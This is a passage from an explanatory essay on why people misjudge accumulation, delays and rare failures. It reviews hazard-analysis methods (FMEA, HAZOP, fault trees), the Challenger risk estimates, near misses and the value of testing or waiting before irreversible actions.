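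Researchers disagree about whether people's difficulty in understanding accumulation reflects faulty reasoning or a faulty test. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, named the difficulty stock-flow failure and treated it as a basic error of reasoning. In a series of experiments, they found that neither trouble with graphs, nor an unfamiliar setting, nor lack of motivation accounted for it. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the way researchers presented the problem hid what participants understood. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reports an experiment with 400 people that reproduced the failure but also identified several factors that affected people's answers.

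Both sides may be partly right. People may understand accumulation when prompted to think about it, but fail to apply it when they can match shapes on a graph instead. If so, operators in a control room could still make this error, because they get much of their information from graphs and gauges and may not be prompted.

### Delays and side effects

Accumulation becomes much harder to manage when an action takes time to work. Sterman studied this with the beer game, a board game in which four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a beer supply chain. Each week the players fill the orders they receive and place orders of their own. Orders and shipments both take time to arrive, and the players may not talk to each other. They pay for every case they hold and twice as much for every case they owe. Customers buy four cases a week for the first few weeks, then eight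 a week for the rest of the game.

That single step is the only disturbance, yet orders and stocks usually swing widely for months of game time, and the swings get larger towards the factory. In Sterman's 1989 results from 11 teams with complete and accurate records, costs averaged about ten times what a sensible ordering rule would have produced. Players who sketched what they thought customers had ordered typically drew a large rise and fall, blaming customers for swings that the players' own orders had caused.

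Sterman attributed most of the trouble to players giving too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. His analysis suggested that they gave it only about a third of the weight they gave to beer on the shelf. Suppose that a retailer wants 12 more cases and that deliveries take four weeks. If the retailer looks only at the shelf, they will see the same shortage each week and order another 12 cases, so they will have ordered 48 by the time the first delivery arrives. An operator who keeps adding heat because the thermometer has not moved yet makes the same mistake, with more serious consequences.

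The players could not see what the others were doing, but people also did badly with full information. In Sterman's companion experiment, one person alone managed an economy's stock of capital equipment, with full information on the screen, and had to meet a demand that again rose just once. The average cost was about thirty times the lowest possible. Other researchers have since reproduced these errors many times with different tasks.

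In an experiment by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, a dozen participants governed Tanaland, a fictional region of East Africa, and could order almost any measure. Most improved the food supply and medical care, which went well until the population outgrew the harvests and famine followed. Some drilled wells to water more cattle and later ran out of groundwater. Participants correctly predicted the intended effect of each measure but had not considered the side effect that caused the damage.

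In a larger study, 48 students each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town named Lohhausen. Their results varied widely, and intelligence test scores explained little of the variation. The more successful mayors asked more often why something had happened, and they checked their guesses, while the less successful ones tended to treat their first guess as fact. This correlation doesn't show that asking why led to success, because a mayor whose town is thriving may have more time to ask. Every experiment of this type also treats the program's output as the correct prediction, so a participant who disagrees with the program about African agriculture is marked wrong but may be right about the real world.

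Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, used simulated forest fires, whose basic behaviour is less open to argument. Participants acted as a fire chief who received reports and sent out units. When Brehmer and his colleague Allard delayed the reports, performance fell badly, and participants did not learn to compensate, though they could have done so by letting the units act on what they saw. A late report can greatly understate the size of a fire, because a fire that spreads outwards at a steady speed grows in area with the square of time. If a report shows the fire as it was ten minutes after it started and arrives ten minutes late, the real fire covers four times the area in the report.

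### Feeling that one understands

People could avoid many of these mistakes if they knew when to distrust their own predictions, but the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that they often do not. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants rated from one to seven how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings dropped after they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth.

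People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes, so general overconfidence does not explain the illusion of explanatory depth. Later studies found the illusion in children and in both expert and novice adults. In one extension of this research, the psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people to draw a bicycle or pick out the correct drawing. Many, including some regular cyclists, put the chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer.

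Regular use of a device may even strengthen people's illusion that they understand it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves carry sound. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake information they could easily look up for knowledge they already have. This mistake is serious in an emergency, when there may be no time to look anything up.

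Rozenblit and Keil's procedure can also serve as an easy check before an irreversible action. The person about to act explains aloud, step by step, how the action will produce the intended result. Explaining will not supply a missing step, and a fluent person can explain a false model very well. But it often reveals a gap the person had not noticed, while there is still time to find out more.

### What experience adds

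Experienced operators know how a system normally behaves, and they need that knowledge to notice a fault. In *Modeling the Effect of Trend Information on Human Failure Detection and Diagnosis*, Owen (2010) had people monitor a simulated lunar lander, press a button when they thought something had failed, and then pick the fault from a list. In half of the runs, an extra display showed how the readings had been changing. With this display, people noticed faults sooner and diagnosed them more accurately, but they were no better at telling whether there was a fault, and false alarms seemed to increase. The type of fault and the lander's path also affected performance, as Owen had expected, since both shape an operator's idea of normal behaviour. A graph of past readings means operators don't have to remember them, but they still have to know which changes are normal.

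Klein had long admired expert intuition and Kahneman had long documented its errors, but in a joint 2009 paper they found that they largely agreed. They concluded that an intuitive judgement deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and if the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Firefighters and intensive-care nurses often meet both conditions, while people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts do not. An expert's confidence does not show that a judgement is reliable, because people can feel just as sure of a pattern that does not exist.

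Poor feedback can teach people something false. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who kept correctly predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease and making his own predictions come true.

Everyday faults suit intuition quite well. A pump that trips every week gives an operator about 1,500 lessons in a thirty-year career. A failure that strikes a plant once in 200 years, on average, gives the same operator a

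1 − (199/200)³⁰ ≈ 14%

chance of seeing it even once, and one example is not enough to learn a pattern from. So the condition about practice and feedback fails. Worse, the feedback that does arrive is misleading, since on nearly every day of those thirty years a dangerous shortcut saves time and does no harm.

The condition about regularity fails because a rare accident often comes from a combination of faults that has not occurred before, so there may be no familiar sign that precedes it. The signs operators have learned may even mislead them. Brooker, in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, borrows the term "wicked" for settings in which the cases people learn from do not match the cases they must judge, and applies it to Chernobyl. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test that ended in the 1986 explosion there, later asked how operators could have "compensated for design errors they did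 not know about". He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but he was right about at least one error, which affected the emergency shutdown. In the operators' experience, the shutdown button reduced the reactor's power. With nearly all the control rods withdrawn, as they were that night, pressing it first increased the power in the lower part of the core, because the rods had graphite tips that pushed out water as they entered. Ordinary operation would not have taught the crew this. They could have foreseen it only by reasoning from the design of the rods, and nobody had given them the information they needed.

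## Listing what could go wrong and judging how likely it is

The Chernobyl operators did not know something about the control rods that other people knew. Hazard analysis, which is any organised procedure for listing what could go wrong with a system, is meant to prevent this. Most such procedures bring together people who know the system in different ways. For example, a designer knows why a valve is there, and an operator knows that it sticks in winter. When they list possible failures together, each can see what the other left out.

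Three of the best-known procedures are FMEA, HAZOP and the fault tree, and a small example shows how they differ. An operator pumps a flammable liquid into a tank, and gas leaves through a vent as the liquid comes in. The designers have added a relief valve in case the vent is shut, as it was in the ICI accident. The valve should open by itself if the pressure gets too high.

### Three ways to make the list

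Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part or step by step. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) traces it to a military procedure of 1949, and hospitals now use it too. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the usual steps. A team of people from different backgrounds draws the process as a flowchart and lists how each step could fail, with causes and effects. They score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and how hard it would be to notice. They multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and recommend changes to reduce the risks. Part of the table for the tank might look like this, with invented scores.

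| Step | Failure | Effect | Severity | Probability | Hard to notice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the vent | Vent left shut | Pressure bursts the tank | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Start the pump | Pump does not start | Filling is late | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Watch the level | Gauge sticks | Liquid spills from the vent | 6 | 5 | 6 | 180 |

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from what the process is supposed to do. The method comes from ICI, where in 1963 three people began meeting regularly to go through the design of a new phenol plant. A HAZOP team divides the plant into sections, called nodes, and states the purpose of each one. The purpose of the vent pipe, for example, is to let gas out as fast as liquid comes in. The team then applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each purpose. For every deviation, it looks for possible causes, works out the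 consequences, notes the existing safeguards and recommends others if they seem too weak.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No gas gets out | Vent shut, or ice in the pipe | Pressure bursts the tank | Relief valve |
| More | Gas has to leave faster than planned | Somebody fits a larger pump | Vent is too narrow and pressure rises | Relief valve |
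| Reverse | Air comes in | Operators drain the tank | Air mixes with flammable vapour | None |

In the last row no part has failed, so a team that went through the parts one at a time could easily miss it.

A fault tree works backwards from a single unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Its branches meet at "gates". An event above an OR gate happens if any of the events below it happens, and an event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. For the tank, the tree comes to

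tank bursts = (vent left shut OR vent blocked by ice) AND relief valve fails.

If the analysts know how often each cause occurs, they can calculate how often the event at the top should occur. Suppose that operators leave the vent shut in 1 filling out of 100, that ice blocks it in 1 out of 1,000, and that the relief valve fails to open 1 time in 200 when needed. Then the chance of a burst in any one filling is about

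(0.01 + 0.001) × 0.005 = 0.000055,

or 1 in 18,000. But the multiplication assumes that the relief valve fails independently of the vent. If the frost that blocks the vent also freezes the relief valve half the time, the chance becomes

0.01 × 0.005 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00055,

which is ten times higher. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, mention a real one at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together.

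(A newer method, STPA, concentrates on how each controller, human or machine, could give an unsafe command.)

### How much the lists leave out

In 2009 Shebl's group recruited one team at each of two teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. Both teams carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

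The teams described the same main steps in the process, and a researcher recorded those steps too after following pharmacists round the wards for two weeks. The teams differed over how the process fails, which Klein and Besuijen treated as a separate part of a mental model.

Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with the trust's incident reports from the previous three years. Twenty-two reports were relevant, and the teams had listed the kind of failure involved in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine concerned missed doses, which neither team had listed even though they were the most common kind of incident in the reports. The remaining two concerned prescriptions that specified the wrong route of administration. A flowchart of what staff do may make omissions hard to see, because it has no separate box for a missed dose.

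Twenty-two reports is a small sample, and staff don't report every incident. Still, these incidents had already happened in the teams' own hospitals, so the test was easy. The teams relied on their own experience, and Shebl and colleagues conclude that such teams also need other sources of information. Asking more colleagues could help, but only three of the 56 staff members invited to check the lists replied. One of them, a consultant, noticed that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

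HAZOP did somewhat better in earlier tests by a researcher named Suokas, which Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, summarise. Suokas used three measures:

- Reliability is the share of all the hazards found in an experiment that one person or team found. With HAZOP it reached 100% in only one of three studies, and it fell as low as 50% when the count included events that could lead to an accident and permanent pitfalls in the workplace.
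- Coverage is the share of the hazards a method is meant to find that it did find, again out of those that came up in the experiment. For HAZOP it was 89%.
- Validity is the share of the hazards in accident reports that the method had also found. For HAZOP it was 71%.

The validity figure matters most to somebody about to start up a plant, because it compares the list of hazards with something other than the analysts' own ideas. It can still overstate how well the method works, since a plant may close before some of its hazards have caused an accident. Suokas's studies also give little support for relying solely on the most experienced analyst, who in one case found the fewest hazards.

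### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, tagging them and putting them back. If half the fish in a later catch have tags, the biologists infer that they tagged about half the fish in the lake. Caseley and colleagues applied this method, called capture-recapture, to hazards.

Let one team find *N*₁ hazards and another *N*₂, with *N*₁₂ on both lists. If the teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find, the share of the second list that the first team also found, *N*₁₂ / *N*₂, estimates the share of all hazards that the first team found. Dividing *N*₁ by that share gives

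estimated total = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂.

The opportunity to test this came from the UK Ministry of Defence, which was paying two competing contractors to develop the same piece of equipment, to be fitted to a land vehicle. Both had to follow the same safety standard, and they put similar effort into the work. At the end of this phase, an independent safety auditor compared their lists of hazards. One had 40, the other 41, and 35 were on both, so the estimated total was

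40 × 41 / 35 ≈ 47.

The contractors had therefore found about 85% and 87% of the hazards. Together they listed 46, which suggests that both missed only about one. Some hazards that only one contractor listed look obvious, such as poor ventilation and excessive vibration.

An auditor had made the same comparison halfway through, when the lists looked much less complete. Without some optional extras that the ministry later dropped, they contained 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 on both. That gives an estimated total of about 68, of which one contractor had found 67% and the other 49%. Caseley and colleagues think the improvement may show the process maturing. But the estimated total also fell from 68 to 47, and it is hard to see why about a third of the hazards would have disappeared. Part of the change probably came from how the hazards were matched. A different auditor matched them each time,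 without seeing the earlier result, and had to judge whether one contractor's "human error" was the same hazard as the other's "inadequate training".

Shebl and colleagues did not apply the formula to their hospital teams, but their figures allow it:

50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147.

By this estimate, each team found about a third of the possible failures. The two lists together contained 83 different failures, so about 64 would have been on neither list.

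Estimates like these tend to be too low, because some hazards are easy for everyone. Suppose that a system has 100 hazards. Forty are easy, and each team has a 95% chance of finding any one of them. Sixty are hard, and the chance is only 20%. Each team will find about 38 easy hazards and 12 hard ones, 50 in all. About 36 of the easy ones will be on both lists, but only 2 or 3 of the hard ones. With about 38.5 shared hazards, the formula gives

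50 × 50 / 38.5 ≈ 65.

Each team would seem to have found 77% of the hazards when it had really found half. The same thing happens whenever hazards vary in difficulty and both teams find the same ones difficult. If *p* is the chance that a team finds a given hazard, the formula gives roughly the true total multiplied by

(average of *p*)² / (average of *p*²),

and this fraction is below 1 unless *p* is the same for every hazard. Nor can the formula allow for a hazard that no team could find, such as one that depends on a fact nobody in the room knows.

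The estimate can also be too high if two teams describe the same failure in different words and nobody notices, because the number of shared failures is then too small. This could easily have happened with the hospital lists, so the figure of 147 suggests that a great deal was missing but is not a reliable count.

### Why the gaps persist

Some gaps probably come from the way teams work through a plant. In *Results Matter*, the engineer MacGregor compared HAZOPs of real oil and gas facilities with a method he promotes, process flow failure modes. In his method, an analyst prepares for the team meeting by following the flow through the drawings, imagining each component failing in turn, and writing down the causes for the team to discuss. At a heavy oil facility, the HAZOP team had listed 58 different causes, and his method produced 93. At a natural gas well, the figures were 67 and 119.

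MacGregor was comparing a method he favours with one he criticises, and a longer list is not necessarily more useful. He suspects that the HAZOP team at the heavy oil facility was tired or short of time. This is believable, because the team roughly matched his method on the first two sections, then listed 39% as many causes on the third and 20% on the last. At the gas well the HAZOP did relatively better towards the end, so tiredness cannot fully explain the shortfall. The HAZOP teams also listed things his method had missed, including the danger of forest fires and concerns about maintenance, most of which only people who worked at the site could have known.

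Other gaps come from rules about what is worth discussing. AIChE's 2025 review of common oversights describes teams that dismiss a severe accident because it would require two independent failures, which they call "double jeopardy". A team following that rule would never discuss the tank in the example above, which bursts only if the vent is blocked and the relief valve fails. AIChE objects that past catastrophes have mostly come from several failures close together. It says teams also neglect human error and rare but devastating events.

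MacGregor cites a study of 21 major industrial accidents in the United States between 1998 and 2008, in which the most common contributing factor was failure to identify a credible cause during the hazard review. This finding is a good reason to worry about incomplete lists, but it doesn't measure how incomplete they usually are. Companies often fix the hazards they find, so the accidents that still happen probably come disproportionately from hazards they missed.

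*Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. It concludes that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees a complete list of hazards, partly because both depend on how well people imagine what could go wrong. By then, attempts to automate part of a HAZOP had not been fully satisfactory. Engineers have since begun to try AI systems that draft hazard analyses.

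### What people do not notice is missing

In a well-known series of experiments from 1978, people mostly did not allow for what a list left out, which makes an incomplete list more harmful. The experiments, reported in *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the original paper), used a fault tree for a car that will not start. The complete tree had six branches for specific problems and one for "all other problems". Some students saw this tree, and others saw a version missing three of the six. All the students were told that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. They then estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

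People who saw a shortened tree should have counted the missing problems under "all other problems". The table gives the average answers, in failures per 100.

| Branch | Complete tree | Without starting, ignition and mischief | Without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
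| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students who saw a full tree of reasons a car might not start attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Students who saw the tree without those branches assigned only about 6 more failures to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches that remained. In a further study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

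Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience took the same test. Those who saw the tree without starting, ignition and mischief assigned 21.5 failures to "all other problems", but the answers of mechanics who saw the complete tree implied that it should have been 44.1. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 16 of the 38 missing failures to "all other problems", a much larger share than the students did. These figures are rough, though, since one group had only 13 mechanics and the other 16. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

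None of these figures measures how often cars really fail for each reason. The "correct" answers are those of the people who saw the complete tree, and their answers also depend on how the tree divides up the problems. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. An analyst could therefore make a risk look larger or smaller by dividing it differently, without changing any facts.

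Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give "all other problems" too little:

- Availability: causes that are not on the page do not come to mind, so people judge them to be rare.
- Ambiguity: people do think of a missing cause, but file it under a branch they can see. A loose wire might count as a battery problem or an ignition problem.
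- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree would not have left out anything important, so whatever remains must be small.

The researchers varied how trustworthy the tree seemed, and separately watched people think of causes and sort them into categories. Availability, or how easily causes came to mind, was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse where the categories were unclear. The tree's credibility explained none of the effect. If missing causes don't come to mind, readers of a hazard analysis need help to think of them, perhaps by making their own list before they see the official one. A warning that the analysis is incomplete might be enough if the problem were too much trust in it.

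Ease of recall also distorts people's judgement of risks they do remember. Slovic and colleagues report that people thought murder killed about as many Americans as strokes did, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. Newspapers at the time ran far more stories about murder than about disease, although the researchers note that this coverage may have reflected readers' interests.

### How sure people are of their estimates

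Calibration is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A well-calibrated person who gives 100-to-1 odds of being right should be wrong about once in a hundred times. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were wrong 27% of the time.

Experts can do just as badly when they have to go beyond their data. In one study, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges did. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of that would have been

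0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%.

Errors of this kind enter fault trees because someone has to estimate the probability of causes that have rarely or never occurred. In 1975 a large US government study calculated the chance that a reactor core would melt. A committee that reviewed it three years later was "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much.

### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he described estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranging from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for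 300 years and expect to lose only one.

These figures could be compared with a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He thought special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two such rockets. NASA officials replied that the count came from unmanned rockets, and that with people on board the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

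He made his own estimate for the shuttle's main engines, which played no part in the accident. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so the engineers were clearly solving problems. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would still bring at least one surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on each mission, so one surprise in that time meant a chance of

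500 / 250,000 = 1 in 500

for each engine on each mission. Because the shuttle could abort its flight safely on two engines, he did not multiply this by three, but he saw no grounds for putting the risk of mission failure from the engines any lower.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of mission failure from the main engines |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
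| Feynman, counting only unknown problems | At least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster could not settle how likely a fatal accident was. If the risk was 1% per flight, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 would return safely.

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of a successful Moon mission. This discouraged NASA from making more calculations of this kind, and it relied on FMEA and other methods that don't give overall probabilities until after the Challenger accident.

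### Near misses that look like successes

The joints of the space shuttles' booster rockets contained rubber seals called O-rings. On several missions before the Challenger accident, flown by Challenger and other shuttles, hot gas had eroded these seals or leaked past them. The designers had not expected any erosion, but officials took the shuttles' safe return as evidence that they could accept it.

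NASA officials claimed that the Space Shuttle's O-rings had "a safety factor of three" because gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius on one flight, while in a test a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge has not fallen down, but the beam was not supposed to crack, and nobody knows how far the next crack will go. A formula for predicting the erosion did not help, because the measurements behind it ranged from half to twice the predicted values.

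A small calculation shows what the officials were overlooking. Suppose that an engineer starts out 10% sure that a joint is badly designed, and that a bad joint would show erosion on half of its flights and a good one on 1 flight in 100. After seeing erosion once, the engineer should be

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 85%

sure that the design is bad. If a bad joint destroys the shuttle on only 1 flight in 50, the safe landing barely changes this figure. The erosion is the informative part of the flight, and people who record the flight simply as a success throw it away.

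Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, showed that this habit extends beyond the shuttle managers. They had students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose project failed.

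In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt that the risk was lower, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Asking operators to estimate that probability might therefore not reveal that they have become less careful. However, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), a study of why people prepare too little for known hazards such as hurricanes, concluded that a near miss can either increase or reduce the risks people take afterwards.

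### The trouble with multiplying scores

FMEA avoids explicit probabilities by using scores from 1 to 10. These scores are ordinal, meaning that they show which of two things is greater but not by how much, but multiplying them treats the steps between scores as if they were equal. On the hospital study's probability scale, a score of 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant about once a month and 9 meant once every three or four days. A failure scored 8 was therefore about six times as frequent as one scored 5, while a failure scored 9 was eight or nine times as frequent as one scored 8.

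Shebl and colleagues give an example. One failure scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for difficulty of noticing. Another scores 8, 3 and 8. Both products are 192, so a frequent nuisance ranks level with a rare serious injury. If the team then raises each severity score by one point, the products become

4 × 8 × 8 = 256 and 9 × 3 × 8 = 216.

The nuisance now ranks well above the serious injury, although each became worse by one point. For irreversible mistakes, the serious injury should rank higher.

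Small disagreements about scores can also reverse the ranking. In the table for the tank, the shut vent scored 189 and the sticking gauge 180. If the team had given a burst tank 8 for severity instead of 9, the vent would have scored 168 and the gauge would have come first. Disagreements of this size and larger are common. The two hospital teams gave markedly different scores and so set different priorities. Caseley and colleagues compared the 35 hazards that both contractors had listed and found that the contractors agreed on the severity of 23. They were three grades apart on two, which one contractor considered negligible and the other catastrophic. Some of these differences were reasonable because one contractor's design used more toxic materials.

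The hospital teams' scores also bore little relation to the incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams also scored the failures as more severe, but they were not necessarily wrong. The reports recorded the harm that had occurred, which was slight or none. The teams may have been thinking of the worst that could happen, which is reasonable in a procedure meant to prevent disasters.

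### What an incomplete list is good for

These lists can be useful without being complete. Shebl and colleagues found fault with almost every stage of FMEA, but still call it a useful tool for helping people from different professions understand a process they share. They advise hospitals not to rely on it alone when deciding what to fix. In the same study, preventing every failure on the two lists would have avoided 13 of the 22 reported incidents.

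Stamatelatos and colleagues make a stronger claim, that fault trees and the risk calculations built on them have repeatedly uncovered weaknesses that some of the best safety experts had missed, especially combinations of common and almost harmless events. They were writing a handbook to promote the method at NASA, and they give no count of these successes. But the claim fits what is known about mental simulation, in which people follow one short chain of causes at a time. A fault tree keeps all the branches on paper while people think about one of them, so it should help most with combinations.

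Comparing lists also let the ministry tell the winning contractor, at the end of the defence project, about hazards it might have missed. Duplicating the work costs money, but the two hospital teams together listed 83 different failures, while each team alone listed 50. For a step that nobody can undo, adding a second team that works separately seems better than having the first team meet for longer.

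The pruned trees suggest that a tidy diagram can make people stop looking. For the most severe accidents, AIChE recommends that the team assume the accident happens and work out how to detect it and limit the damage, rather than drop the subject when they can't find a cause. Premortems apply a similar assumption to plans. A team that cannot think of anything that would make a compressor shake until it leaks can still fit a vibration sensor and a gas detector.

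## Acting when there is only one attempt

Once a team has listed the possible failures and roughly judged how likely they are, it can go ahead, test first, wait until it knows more, or stop.

### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose that a company is about to fill a new tank for the first time. There is a chance *p* that the tank has a bad weld and will burst, causing a loss *L*. If the tank holds, the company gains *B*. A pressure test costs *c* and finds a bad weld with probability *d*. If it finds one, the company stops, and stopping is worth nothing. To keep things simple, the test never condemns a sound tank. On average, going straight ahead is worth

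(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*,

and testing first is worth

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* − *c*.

Testing is therefore better than going straight ahead when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

that is, when the average loss the test prevents is greater than what the test costs.

Let the chance of a bad weld be 5%, the test's chance of finding it 60% and the cost of the test £10,000. If the tank will hold a flammable liquid and a burst would cost £1 million, the test prevents an average loss of

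0.05 × 0.6 × £1,000,000 = £30,000,

so the company should test. If the tank will hold water and a burst would cost £100,000, the test saves only £3,000 on average, and the company should fill the tank without it.

The benefit *B* affects whether to stop, but not whether to test before going ahead. With the flammable liquid, testing and then filling is worthwhile only if *B* is above about £32,000. Below that, the company should leave the tank empty.

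A clean test does not make the tank safe, either. The chance that a tank which has passed still has a bad weld is

(0.05 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.05 × 0.6) ≈ 2.1%.

The company might accept that risk for one tank, but most of the hundred imaginary plants described earlier were destroyed within fifty trials at about the same risk.

All of these inputs are uncertain. The figure for *p* covers only the failures somebody thought of, and there are usually others. Often *d* is the hardest to know, because a test finds only the faults that show up under test conditions. Averages suit a company that fills many tanks and can set its savings against its losses. A company that a single burst would bankrupt can't recover the loss on later tanks, so it may sensibly pay more for a test than the formula allows.

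### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting can work like a test if the people who wait will learn something. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this for decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land, and the French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the simplest version, which has two periods. The owner can develop the land in either period but cannot undo the development. At the start of the second period, the owner learns what the wild land is worth.

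Suppose the owner of a forest could clear it for farming, but there is a 50% chance that the forest will turn out to contain something valuable, such as a plant that yields a drug.

| Choice | Value now | Value later | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Keep the forest for good | 10 | 150 or 20, so 85 on average | 95 |
| Wait, then choose | 10 | 150 if the owner keeps it, 90 if the owner clears it, so 120 on average | 130 |

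An analyst who compares only the first two rows will recommend clearing the forest. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages in this way. Waiting is better because the owner can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it does not.

If the owner waited but learned nothing, the best choice in the second period would be to clear the forest, for a total of 10 + 90 = 100. The information is therefore worth 30, and the delay costs 20. Arrow and Fisher's option value is the 30. It can never be negative, because

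average of the better outcome ≥ better of the two averages.

This holds even for an owner who does not mind risk.

The losses from delay can still exceed the value of the information. In *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out that waiting gains nothing if nobody can learn anything by it, and that waiting can also do irreversible harm, as it may with climate change. Option value is not always large. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the chapter describes, it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

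An operator in an emergency often cannot wait, because the reactor is losing cooling water or the aircraft is losing height, but may still be able to choose a step that is easier to reverse. The Kegworth pilots kept more options open when they throttled back the right engine than when they shut it down.

### The ball, the ramp and the cup

johnswentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try*, describe a workshop in which people practise on a harmless problem with only one attempt. A metal ball will roll down a flexible toy-car track and off the edge of a table. Participants have to place a cup on the floor so that the ball lands in it. They may measure whatever they like and make partial runs, such as throwing the ball through the air or stopping it at the bottom of the ramp. They get only one full run.

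Most people treat this as a school physics problem. If the ball drops a height *h*₁ on the ramp and then falls *h*₂ to the floor, and all the energy from the ramp becomes forward motion, it lands at a distance of

2 × √(*h*₁ × *h*₂).

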